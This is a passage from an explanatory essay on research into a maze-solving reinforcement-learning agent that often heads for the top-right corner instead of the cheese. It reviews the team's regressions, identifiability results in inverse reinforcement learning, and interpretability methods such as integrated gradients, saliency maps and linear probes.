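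A regression on several distances should separate their effects, since each coefficient describes the effect of one distance with the others held fixed. When the variables overlap heavily (multicollinearity), however, the data contain few cases in which one changes without the other, and the coefficients become unstable. If two distances are almost identical, a model that gives each a coefficient of −0.5 makes nearly the same predictions as one that gives the first −2.5 and the second +1.5. A small change in the data can therefore move the fit from the first model to the second, in which a distance that discourages the mouse appears to encourage it.

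The variance inflation factor measures how bad the problem is. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a variable's variation that can be predicted from all the others. Mini and colleagues treat a value above 4 as a warning. All six distances exceeded 4, and the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the top right had values near 108. The other variables account for about 99 percent of the variation in each of those two distances, because the two measure almost the same thing.

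In the March 2023 post, the team fitted all the distances at once, dropped each in turn, and kept the four whose removal lowered the accuracy. Those four predicted 83.3 percent of held-out outcomes, against a baseline of 69.1 percent. Three had negative coefficients, as expected. The fourth, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region, had a coefficient of +1.326, so the mouse seemed more likely to take the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. When fitted alone, the same distance had a negative coefficient. The team said this confused them, and a reader warned them that correlated variables can produce misleading signs.

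For the paper, Mini and colleagues therefore looked for coefficients that kept the same sign. They fitted the six-variable model on 2,000 random splits of the data, with an average accuracy of 84.1 percent, and report that only three variables never changed sign: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and the two distances between the cheese and the decision square. They report the same for 200 models fitted on random subsets of the six variables. A model with just these three distances was 82.4 percent accurate. It got 17.6 percent of outcomes wrong, compared with 28.6 percent for always guessing "cheese", a reduction of a little over a third.

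The paper and the team's earlier write-up of the same analysis disagree on two points. For the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, the paper gives a coefficient of +0.523 in the six-variable model, while the earlier write-up gives −0.523. The minus sign is almost certainly right, because a coefficient that is negative when the variable is used on its own and never changes sign can't have a positive average. They also disagree about whether the coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the top-right square changed sign across the random subsets. The earlier write-up says it did, a few times. This would be easy to explain, since some of the subsets would include a near-duplicate variable, the distance to the 5×5 region. It does little to weaken the case for what is otherwise the strongest predictor.

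There is more reason to question how the team treated the other variables. Adding a fourth distance to the stable three raised the accuracy slightly, but the fourth distance had the opposite sign from the one it had alone, and Mini and colleagues took this as evidence that it was not a meaningful influence. A change of sign doesn't show that. Because the mazes have no loops, the path from the cheese to the top-right square always passes through the decision square, and its length is the sum of two parts:

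steps(cheese, corner) = steps(cheese, decision square) + steps(decision square, corner).

When a model holds the first part fixed, the total grows only if the corner is farther from the decision square. The coefficient of +1.142 on the total may therefore mean that the mouse is more likely to take the cheese when the corner is far away, as one would expect if the two destinations compete. The puzzling +1.326 in the earlier post could have the same explanation. In the team's tests, adding this path length to the three stable distances raised the accuracy to 84.1 percent, as high as with all six. The distance to the corner may be a real influence that the search for stable signs excluded, but these data are not enough to tell.

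### A prediction from three coefficients

The three-variable model has an intercept of 1.355 and the coefficients −1.405, −0.577 and −0.516. Using them requires knowing the units, and Mini and colleagues do not state whether they rescaled the distances. They must have done so. The cheese in these mazes is always outside the top-right 5×5 region and so at least 5 squares from the corner. If the distances were in squares, the weighted sum for cheese 5 squares from the corner and a single step from the decision square would be

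1.355 − 1.405 × 5 − 0.577 × 1 − 0.516 × 1 = −6.76,

which gives a probability of about 0.1 percent. Every other maze would come out lower still, yet the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them.

Distances are usually rescaled by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. Assuming that was done here, a maze where all three distances are average has a weighted sum of 1.355 and a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.355)), or 79.5 percent, which is plausible. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther than average from the top-right square and the other two distances are average, the sum falls to 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05, and the probability to 49 percent. If the decision square is also one standard deviation closer to the cheese than average, both in a straight line and in steps, the sum rises to −0.05 + 0.577 + 0.516 = 1.043 and the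 probability to 74 percent, so being near the cheese can largely make up for the cheese being in an unfamiliar place.

Such figures are only illustrative. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients and put more weight on their signs and stability. The model also assumes that each extra unit of distance changes the log-odds by the same amount. The effect of distance seemed fairly smooth to the team, but the arrows in wall-free mazes suggest that the cheese's influence drops abruptly. Both could be true, because an abrupt drop that comes at a different distance in each maze would look smooth when averaged over thousands of mazes.

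None of the eleven variables directly measures maze size, either. Every distance in a small maze is short, and only a large maze can have cheese very far from the corner. Large mazes may also differ in other ways that affect the network, such as having more junctions. Some of what looks like an effect of distance could therefore be an effect of size.

### Editing the maze by hand

A more direct way to test whether a distance matters is to change it and keep everything else the same. Mini and colleagues used a maze editor they had built to make a pair of mazes, one with a much longer path from the decision square to the cheese. The cheese, the decision square and the corner are in the same places in both mazes, so all the straight-line distances are the same. The arrows show that the network is far less likely to turn towards the cheese in the maze with the longer path.

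This test avoids several of the problems with the regressions. The size of the maze and the distances that normally rise and fall with path length stay the same. The arrows also show the network's probabilities at the decision square, so the result can't be due to the mouse having more opportunities to go wrong on a longer path. The team reports that such edits reliably lowered the probability of moving towards the cheese. The evidence is informal, though, because they published examples rather than a count over many edited mazes. Lengthening a path also means moving walls, so the network might be responding to the new arrangement of walls near the decision square rather than to the path's length.

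Changing the straight-line distance while keeping the number of steps fixed is harder, because the cheese or the decision square has to move. The team made fewer edits of this kind, and the results were mixed.

### The doubtful effect of straight-line distance

The March 2023 post presented the straight-line effect as one of its main findings, and the paper says that visual proximity to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it. If the effect is real, the network responds to how close the cheese looks as well as to the length of the path.

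Mini and colleagues tested the importance of each stable distance by leaving it out of the model. Accuracy was 82.4 percent with all three distances. It fell to 75.9 percent without the distance from the cheese to the top-right square, but only to 81.9 percent without the number of steps to the cheese and 81.7 percent without the straight-line distance to the cheese. The last two losses are small because each distance can substitute for the other. Leaving out both lowered accuracy to 77.3 percent, so together they add about 5 points. But the evidence that straight-line distance has an effect of its own is a difference of only 0.7 points, or about 37 of 5,239 mazes.

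In a second batch of 10,000 runs, the team found that leaving out the straight-line distance no longer reduced the accuracy, although their other results held up. The paper mentions a second set of mazes only as support for its conclusions, though it does describe the team as more cautious about straight-line distance than about path length. Turner later regretted making the straight-line effect a headline result.

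Results were similar for the other networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. Mini and colleagues fitted the three-variable model to the networks with n = 3 to n = 15, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the n = 1 and n = 2 networks, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. The number of steps to the cheese and the distance from the cheese to the top-right square both had negative coefficients in all thirteen networks. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese was exactly zero in three networks (n = 3, 11 and 12), positive in one (n = 14), and close to zero in two more.

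A zero coefficient here is weak evidence against an effect, because the ℓ1 penalty tends to remove one of two overlapping variables when there are few mazes to tell them apart. The division between them can be arbitrary. For the n = 5 network, the coefficients for steps and straight-line distance were −0.577 and −0.516 in the large data set, and −0.348 and −0.745 in the smaller one. Their order reversed, but both pairs add up to −1.093. The data determine fairly well how much closeness to the cheese affects this network's choices, but not how much of that effect comes from straight-line distance.

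## What behaviour leaves open about the inner process

Running the network in more mazes would make these estimates more precise, but some questions would remain even if researchers knew its action probabilities in every possible maze. Different goals, or different ways of pursuing the same goal, can lead to the same moves. Several mathematical results describe the extent of this ambiguity and which extra observations or assumptions reduce it.

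### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Suppose an agent earns a reward R for moving from state s to state s′, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, except that Φ must be zero in states that end the episode, and define a new reward:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define potential shaping as adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward R for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to every state and γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999 and proved that R and the resulting reward R′ have the same optimal policies in every environment, because the added terms cancel. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on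 entering a state and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, which the discount shrinks to the same amount. Over a whole episode, only −Φ(starting state) remains, and the agent's moves cannot change it.

Suppose a corridor has three squares, A, B and C, with cheese in C. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, all other moves earn nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let Φ(B) = 20 and Φ(A) = Φ(C) = 0.

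| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 |
| B to C (cheese) | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |

Under R′ the mouse appears to like the middle square and dislike cheese, yet its best policy is still to go right. From A, two moves to the right are worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R and 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9 under R′. From B, taking the cheese is worth 10 more than waiting forever under both, since the two choices are worth 10 and 0 under R, and −10 and −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 under R′.

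The condition on final states matters. If Φ(C) were −20 and the other two were zero, entering C would earn 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −8, and the mouse would do better to avoid it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much a policy leaves undetermined. They consider agents that get a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping their choices random. Such an agent gives every action some probability, and the probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another. An ordinary optimizer reveals only which action is best. In a maze, where each action a leads to one particular square s′, their result is that any policy π and any choice of a value v(s) for each square fit exactly one reward function:

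f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′).

The values v are arbitrary, so the policy leaves one number per square undetermined. In a maze with 100 open squares and five actions, the reward function has 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities on each square must add up to 1.

Much of this ambiguity may be harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that it does not matter when every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. Either R or R′ is enough to find the best route in the same corridor. The ambiguity matters when the situation changes. For example, a policy gives no information about the reward for moves that are impossible in its environment, so Langosco and colleagues had to make the wall in CoinRun permeable to see whether the agent would stop there.

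### What further observations can settle

Changing the discount factor to γ = 0.5 makes the two corridor rewards lead to different behaviour. A mouse that earns R still takes the cheese, because the cheese is worth 10 and waiting in B is worth 0. A mouse that earns R′ gets −10 for the cheese and −2/(1 − 0.5) = −4 for waiting, so it goes to the middle square and stays there.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two agents have the same reward function but either different discount factors or environments in which actions have different effects. If the two situations differ enough, the agents' policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. They differ enough when the only solutions to a certain system of linear equations are those in which one agent's values are constant. The proof also assumes that both agents are exactly optimal, that they get the randomness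 bonus, and that the observer knows the bonus, the discount factors, the effects of every action and both complete policies. When the equations are close to having other solutions, small errors in the measured policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

An older result, from Amin and Singh (2016) in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needs no randomness bonus but lets the observer choose the environments. If the observer can give actions any effects they choose, a small number of well-chosen environments determines the reward for each state up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. The one exception is that a constant reward can never be ruled out, because every policy is optimal when all states have the same reward.

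Both remedies have limits that matter for mazes. The added constant is harmless only if the task never ends. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, adding 2 to the reward for every move would make waiting in B worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and the cheese only 12. Cao and colleagues also assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the square the agent arrives in, as R′ does, rearranging the walls cannot distinguish R from R′, because shaping preserves the optimal policies in every layout.

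The hardest assumption to meet is that the reward stays the same. Researchers can't change the discount factor of the trained maze network. They can train another network with a different discount factor, but it may learn a different goal. They can also move the walls, but the regressions suggest that how strongly cheese attracts the mouse depends on position in the maze, so they can't assume that a single reward applies throughout.

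### Reward or planning method

To infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, an observer must assume something about how the agent turns its reward into actions. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Most methods assume the agent is optimal apart from some noise, and Skalse and Abate doubt that any realistic model can be free of error.

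The ambiguity gets much worse if the observer tries to infer the behavioural model as well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The paper is concerned with humans, whose planning has systematic flaws, but its argument is general. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, for example one that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy.

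One less contrived alternative is a perfect minimizer of −R, which acts exactly like a perfect maximizer of R. In the corridor, a mouse that gets +10 for cheese and seeks the highest total goes right, and so does a mouse that gets −10 and seeks the lowest total. They would also act the same in every other maze and at every discount factor, so the remedies in the previous section can't distinguish them.

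Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a policy does not identify the planner and reward behind it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Given any pair that produces the observed policy, a few more lines of code can run it and convert the result into a trivial pair. One such pair has a planner that always outputs the policy and a reward of zero. Another has a planner that looks only one step ahead and a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. The trivial pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation, and reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which a favoured explanation is very short. They conclude that people who agree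 about what others want must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour.

When the mouse controlled by the maze network passes the turning to the cheese, it may value the corner and navigate well, or it may value only cheese and have a systematic planning flaw that sends it to the top right whenever the cheese is far from there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared how much proxy and intended reward an agent earns. It seems sensible to assume that such competent navigation to a single place is not a planning error, but the comparison favours the first explanation only under that assumption.

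Allowing mistaken beliefs adds a third account, in which the mouse wants cheese and acts as if the cheese were always in the corner. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) call an attribution of a goal and beliefs permissible if the system's behaviour would be optimal given that goal and those beliefs. They show that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For instance, any behaviour is optimal if success is equally likely whatever the system does. Most systems have many permissible attributions, so finding a goal and beliefs that fit the mouse's moves gives very weak evidence about the mouse.

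### Predicting the agent in new situations

An observer could try to predict what the agent will do next without finding its true reward. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under assumptions that make prediction easier. The agent chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts is best, the observer can see the quantity the agent maximizes, and the model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

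Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 percent of patients have high blood pressure. The AI must then treat patients who all have high blood pressure because they were given another drug that causes it. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything observable in training. For the new patients, the first and second treatments succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 in one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 in the other. The models can differ because no one has seen how the other 60 percent of patients would respond with high blood pressure. An observer can conclude only that the AI's model gives the second treatment a probability of success between 0.4 lower and 0.8 higher than the first, and so can't rule out either choice.

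These bounds narrow if the new condition was common in training, or if the observer has seen the agent in several environments. The observer can rule out nothing from training behaviour if they know that something has changed but not how, or if the agent maximizes an internal proxy and they know nothing about how it relates to the intended goal. But if they can assume that the proxy indicates success in at least 90 percent of the cases where the treatment succeeds, the bounds widen only to 0.64 worse and 0.82 better.

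The n = 5 maze network does not meet most of these conditions. Training never included cheese outside the top-right region, and the network's goal may be a proxy. These results would therefore not guarantee anything about its behaviour in other mazes, however well researchers knew its behaviour in the training mazes. Mini and colleagues could predict most choices in the test mazes because they had fitted their regressions to other test mazes, which amounts to observing the agent in more environments.

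### Recovering a model of the world

Behaviour can reveal more about what an agent has learned of its environment. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a policy and a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recovers the model from a policy and known goals. The agent takes as input a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability.

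The method gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. One option might be that an action produces a certain outcome at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other that it does so more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so the value of k at which its choice switches shows roughly how likely the outcome is. Richens and colleagues prove that such choices determine the probability P of any outcome to within

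√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for n = 51 and about 0.05 for n = 201. In a test of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank with n at about the predicted rate. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, provably no method can recover anything about these probabilities from the policy. The theorem covers environments that the agent can see completely, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly hidden ones.

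This method does not work on the maze network, which has no input for goals. Moving the cheese is the closest substitute, but the mouse often goes to the corner anyway. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem establishes that a policy encodes a model of the world, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Discounting, shards and a rival utility function

The simplest account of the maze network in terms of a goal gives the cheese a fixed value V₁ and the corner a fixed value V₂, and discounts both by the number of steps it takes to reach them. If the cheese is d₁ steps away and the corner d₂, the mouse should choose the cheese when γ^d₁ · V₁ is larger than γ^d₂ · V₂. Taking logarithms gives

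d₁ − d₂ < ln(V₁/V₂) / ln(1/γ).

This rule doesn't use straight-line distances. It also has only one threshold, so choices between the two places can't determine the values and the discount separately. The mouse should accept a path to the cheese up to 48 steps longer than the path to the corner if the cheese is worth 5 percent more and γ is 0.999, or if it is worth 63 percent more and γ is 0.99.

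Peli, who did the team's statistical work, argued that the apparent effects of straight-line distance rule out such simple utility functions. This argument does not need the doubtful effect of the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese, because the best-supported predictor was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The mouse is less likely to take cheese that is far from the corner, which seems to be the opposite of what simple discounting predicts. For a given number of steps to the cheese, cheese far from the corner usually means that the decision square is far from the corner too, and simple discounting should then make the mouse more likely to take the cheese.

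The team preferred to describe the network in terms of shards, heuristics whose influence on the decision varies with the context. The network might have learned such heuristics in training. When a move in the training mazes clearly led to the cheese and not just to the top-right corner, the cheese was nearly always close to both the mouse and that corner. A cheese-seeking heuristic learned from these moves might be strongest in similar situations and weaken gradually as the cheese gets farther from the mouse or the corner. Peli suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which a fixed utility function could not capture. Even if they do not change, a utility function that reproduced the mouse's choices might have to value the cheese by an odd mixture of distances, and the shard description would then be shorter and more natural.

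Peli also offered a rival utility function that might explain the two strongest effects. On every turn, the agent receives more value the closer it is to the top right, plus a constant amount if it is on the cheese square. Peli assumes that the agent discounts the future and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game, so it expects to stay on the cheese and keep collecting both kinds of value.

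For example, the value per turn could be 1/(1 + distance to the corner), with 0.85 added when the agent is on the cheese. Sitting in the corner is then worth 1 per turn. Sitting on cheese 5 squares from the corner is worth 0.85 + 0.17 = 1.02, so the agent prefers the cheese, but at 10 squares it is worth only 0.94. Discounting would make cheese at the end of a long path less attractive, which is needed to fit the regressions. Peli doubted that a function of this kind would fit the data in detail but said it deserved a fair test. The post did not report such a test, and it did not turn the shard description into a formula whose predictions could be compared with those of the value function.

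The network gives every action some probability, so by Cao and colleagues' result, its policy in any single maze is exactly optimal for some reward function with a randomness bonus. What such a competition could settle is whether one short utility function works across many mazes. The shard view has a similar problem, because a set of heuristics with freely varying influence can also fit any behaviour unless someone specifies in advance what the influence depends on.

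### What a single decision cannot show

The regressions also cannot test the suspicion that the mouse's priorities change along the way, because they use only one choice per maze, made at the decision square. One agent might set the value of the cheese from the layout of the maze and keep it fixed for the whole episode, while another revises it on every square. If the two values agree at the decision square, the agents make the same choice there, and adding more mazes with one such choice each will not distinguish them. Peli notes that testing whether an agent has the same goal throughout a maze requires observations from more than one moment in that maze.

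The arrow plots of whole mazes show which way the mouse tends to move from each square, but not every change of direction is a change of priorities. An agent with fixed values and ordinary discounting might head for the corner from the decision square, but go to the cheese if placed halfway down the cheese path, where the cheese is nearer and the corner farther away. Such an agent should never enter the cheese path by choice and then turn back, because once the discounted value of the cheese is higher than that of the corner, each step towards the cheese increases its advantage. If the arrows reliably led the mouse into the path and then, a few squares later, out again, that would be evidence against fixed values. A tendency to go to the cheese from nearby squares is not such evidence, because agents with fixed or changing priorities would both be expected to show it.

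### Would a stronger learner simply find the cheese?

A reader of Peli's post suspected that the shard-like behaviour was a sign of a weak agent. The reader predicted that, as agents improved, describing them as cheese-finders would become both simpler and more accurate, and asked whether a larger network with a different architecture might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm.

A team member replied that convolutional networks of this kind are badly suited to search, but that this one was not weak. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Networks the team retrained with the same architecture behaved similarly. Even the n = 15 network, which was trained with cheese placed across much of the maze, sometimes went to the top right instead of to the cheese.

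The reader then proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that trains one network to model the environment, a second to estimate value and a third to choose actions. The reader and the team member both expected it to learn the training task faster. They differed on how often it would reach the cheese in test mazes, where the original network's rate was about 69 percent. The team member would not have been surprised by a higher rate, but would have been somewhat surprised by more than 90 percent and very surprised by more than 99 percent. The reader offered to bet at even odds that the rate would exceed 90 percent, and gave a one-in-five probability that it would exceed 99 percent. Neither reported in the thread that they had run the experiment.

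The reader and the team member disagreed less about how changing the training mazes would affect the agent. The reader expected that even slight changes, such as also placing cheese in the bottom-right corner, would produce an agent that nearly always finds the cheese. The team member disagreed about many slight changes, but thought that scattering the same number of cheese positions across the whole maze had a good chance of producing an agent closer to a general cheese-seeker.

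A faster learner does not remove the ambiguity left by training mazes without distant cheese. DreamerV3 might still have an advantage, because its model of the environment has to predict when reward arrives, and with n = 5 the reward is at the cheese, which is often not in the corner square. Whether this would carry over to distant cheese depends on how the model generalizes. A high success rate would make the utility description more convenient, but either an explicit search or a single cheese-seeking heuristic that works everywhere could produce it.

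## Finding the activations that carry the goal

Researchers have to look at the maze network's activations to tell an explicit search from a cheese-seeking heuristic. A single layer produces 32,768 activations for each picture, so researchers first need a way to pick out a few worth studying.

Researchers have four main methods for finding the activations that carry the goal. They can trace an output back to the activations that contributed to it (attribution), train a classifier to read some fact from the activations (a probe), compare the activations on two inputs that differ in one feature, or look at the channels one by one. Attribution is useful when researchers don't yet know what the network represents, because they only have to choose an output. Probes and paired inputs require a guess about which fact matters, but give a more definite answer about that fact.

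### Attribution

Attribution divides credit for an output among the activations in a layer. A simple method multiplies each activation by its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. This can overlook an activation whose effect has levelled off. For example, if the output equals a single activation a until a reaches 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at a = 2 is zero. The activation therefore gets no credit, although setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

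The method of integrated gradients corrects this by following the activations up from zero:

1. Scale all the layer's activations to a tenth of their actual values and compute the gradients.
2. Repeat this at two tenths, three tenths and so on, up to the actual values.
3. Average the gradients for each activation and multiply the average by the activation's actual value.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is ½. The activation gets a credit of 2 × ½ = 1, which is its whole effect. With small enough steps, the credits of all the activations add up to F(a) − F(0).

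*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to a network that plays CoinRun. The paper attributed the network's value estimate to activations in its third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. Only collecting the coin earns reward, so the value estimate amounts to a discounted probability of finishing the level. A positive attribution means that an activation raised this estimate.

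The researchers used non-negative matrix factorization to reduce the 32 channels to a few features. They computed attributions for a few thousand images and put them in a table with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. The factorization approximates each row as a mixture of a few fixed patterns, using no negative numbers. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. They then labelled each pattern by looking at the image patches where it was strongest. With four patterns, the labels were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Each pattern consisted mostly of a single channel.

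Factorizing the activations also gave recognizable features, but attribution was better for finding the important ones because it leaves out channels that respond to something without affecting the output. The labels are less certain than the patterns because they are based on the patches with the strongest responses, which are extreme cases. For one pattern, these patches all contained buzzsaws, but the pattern often responded to platforms without any.

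Some attributions also had the wrong sign, with a buzzsaw appearing to raise the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the cause is correlated variables, which were also a problem in the maze regressions. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, for example, so a positive weight on the coin and a negative weight on the wall can give nearly the same estimate as smaller positive weights on both.

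### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

If the network uses a pattern to detect buzzsaws, removing that pattern should make the agent run into them. Hilton and colleagues tested this by editing the weights of the next layer. If v is the pattern scaled to length 1 and a is the vector of 32 activations at one position, the edited layer behaves as if it received a − (v·a)v, which is a with its component along v removed. Each pattern is mostly one channel, so this is almost the same as disconnecting that channel.

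They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed.

| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

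The buzzsaw edit was specific, since it did not increase failures at enemies. The enemy edit also increased failures at enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. Neither edit shows that the pattern it removed is the only detector. Removing the buzzsaw pattern raised the failure rate by about 12 points, whereas making the buzzsaws invisible raised it by about 32, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the factorization did not find.

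### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues found hardly any interpretable features in a network trained on only 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, as if it had memorized how long the level took, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. They proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network usually develops interpretable features for the aspects of its environment that vary enough in training, and not for others. In CoinRun the arrangement of objects varies, and the features they could interpret corresponded to objects.

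To check this, they varied the number of training levels and trained two networks at each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's eight features were interpretable. The table shows averages over the two networks, and the feature counts are also averaged over the two judges.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
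| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but it rests on rough judgements. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge scored 52.5 percent of the features as interpretable and the other scored 8.75 percent. The judges could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on from its value estimates, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven.

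The maze network was trained on 100,000 mazes that varied a great deal in layout but hardly at all in where the cheese was. It can still have a readable representation of cheese elsewhere, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position. A cheese detector that training builds for the top-right corner will also work in the bottom left.

### The objection to saliency maps

A saliency map attributes a network's output to regions of the input image. A common way to make one is to blur a small region of the image, run the network again, and colour the region according to how much the output changed. Researchers often read the bright regions as what the agent is paying attention to and infer a strategy from them.

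Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some explanations of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a gap through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. They found that saliency maps were poor evidence for the popular idea that agents learn a general strategy of aiming at such gaps. The gap was bright on the maps, but its brightness depended heavily on where it was. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the gap became brighter or dimmer depending on the direction of the shift, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

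In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the score display in four ways. Each change reduced the agent's reward, by varying amounts, but the score's brightness on the maps stayed much the same. Saliency therefore did not reveal how the agent was using the score. The researchers also found no substantial relationship between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, though enemies had seemed to brighten as they approached. They conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't establish them.

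Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran into the same difficulty with a maze network. When they put the mouse equally far from the cheese and the top-right boundary, the saliency map was bright near the cheese, but the mouse moved away from it. They wondered whether the network was treating the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. A mouse already in the corner should then have headed for the cheese, but the network gave that move a probability below 10 percent. The saliency map showed that the cheese affected the output, but not whether it attracted the mouse, repelled it or did something else.

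Attribution to hidden layers has the same weakness. A large contribution from a channel doesn't show what the channel responds to or why. The evidence for the CoinRun features is stronger, mainly because the blinding edits tested specific predictions that could have failed.

### Linear probes and their baselines

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. To build one, researchers run the network on many inputs, store the activations a at one layer, and label each input with the correct answer. They leave the network unchanged and fit a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k, so that the score w_k·a is highest for the correct answer. They then measure the probe's accuracy on inputs not used for fitting. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) uses this method to monitor robots, fitting linear probes to the activations of a network that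 turns camera images and written instructions into movements.

High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence of what the network computes, because the probe may be computing the answer itself. For example, the cheese is visible in the input picture, so a probe could find it from a layer that merely copied the picture. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the raw observation. If this probe is much less accurate than the first, the network has probably done some of the processing needed to extract the information. Equal accuracy would leave open whether the network computed anything.

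Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used such baselines when they probed the Sokoban network for its future moves. They also kept their probes small. The smallest reads the 32 activations at one square and chooses among five answers, so it has only 160 weights (32 × 5) and little capacity to solve the puzzle itself.

The baseline is most informative for facts that are hard to read from the picture, such as which way the path to the cheese leads. It helps little with the position of the cheese, because a good result on the raw picture doesn't show whether the network uses that position.

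Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is also useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which standard analyses of brain scans found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. Probes, attribution and even some causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations, such as the possibility that a probe would do as well on a random network of the same design.

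Poor accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the information may be in the activations in a form that a linear probe can't read. When Arghal and colleagues tried to reconstruct an 11×11 grid from a language model's activations, linear probes identified 39.1 percent of the squares and small neural networks identified 75.7 percent. However, the neural networks are also more capable of computing the answer themselves instead of reading it from the activations.

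Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to compile a large catalogue of facts present in networks' activations. They caution that drawing conclusions from the presence of information still takes care.

### How the search found channel 55

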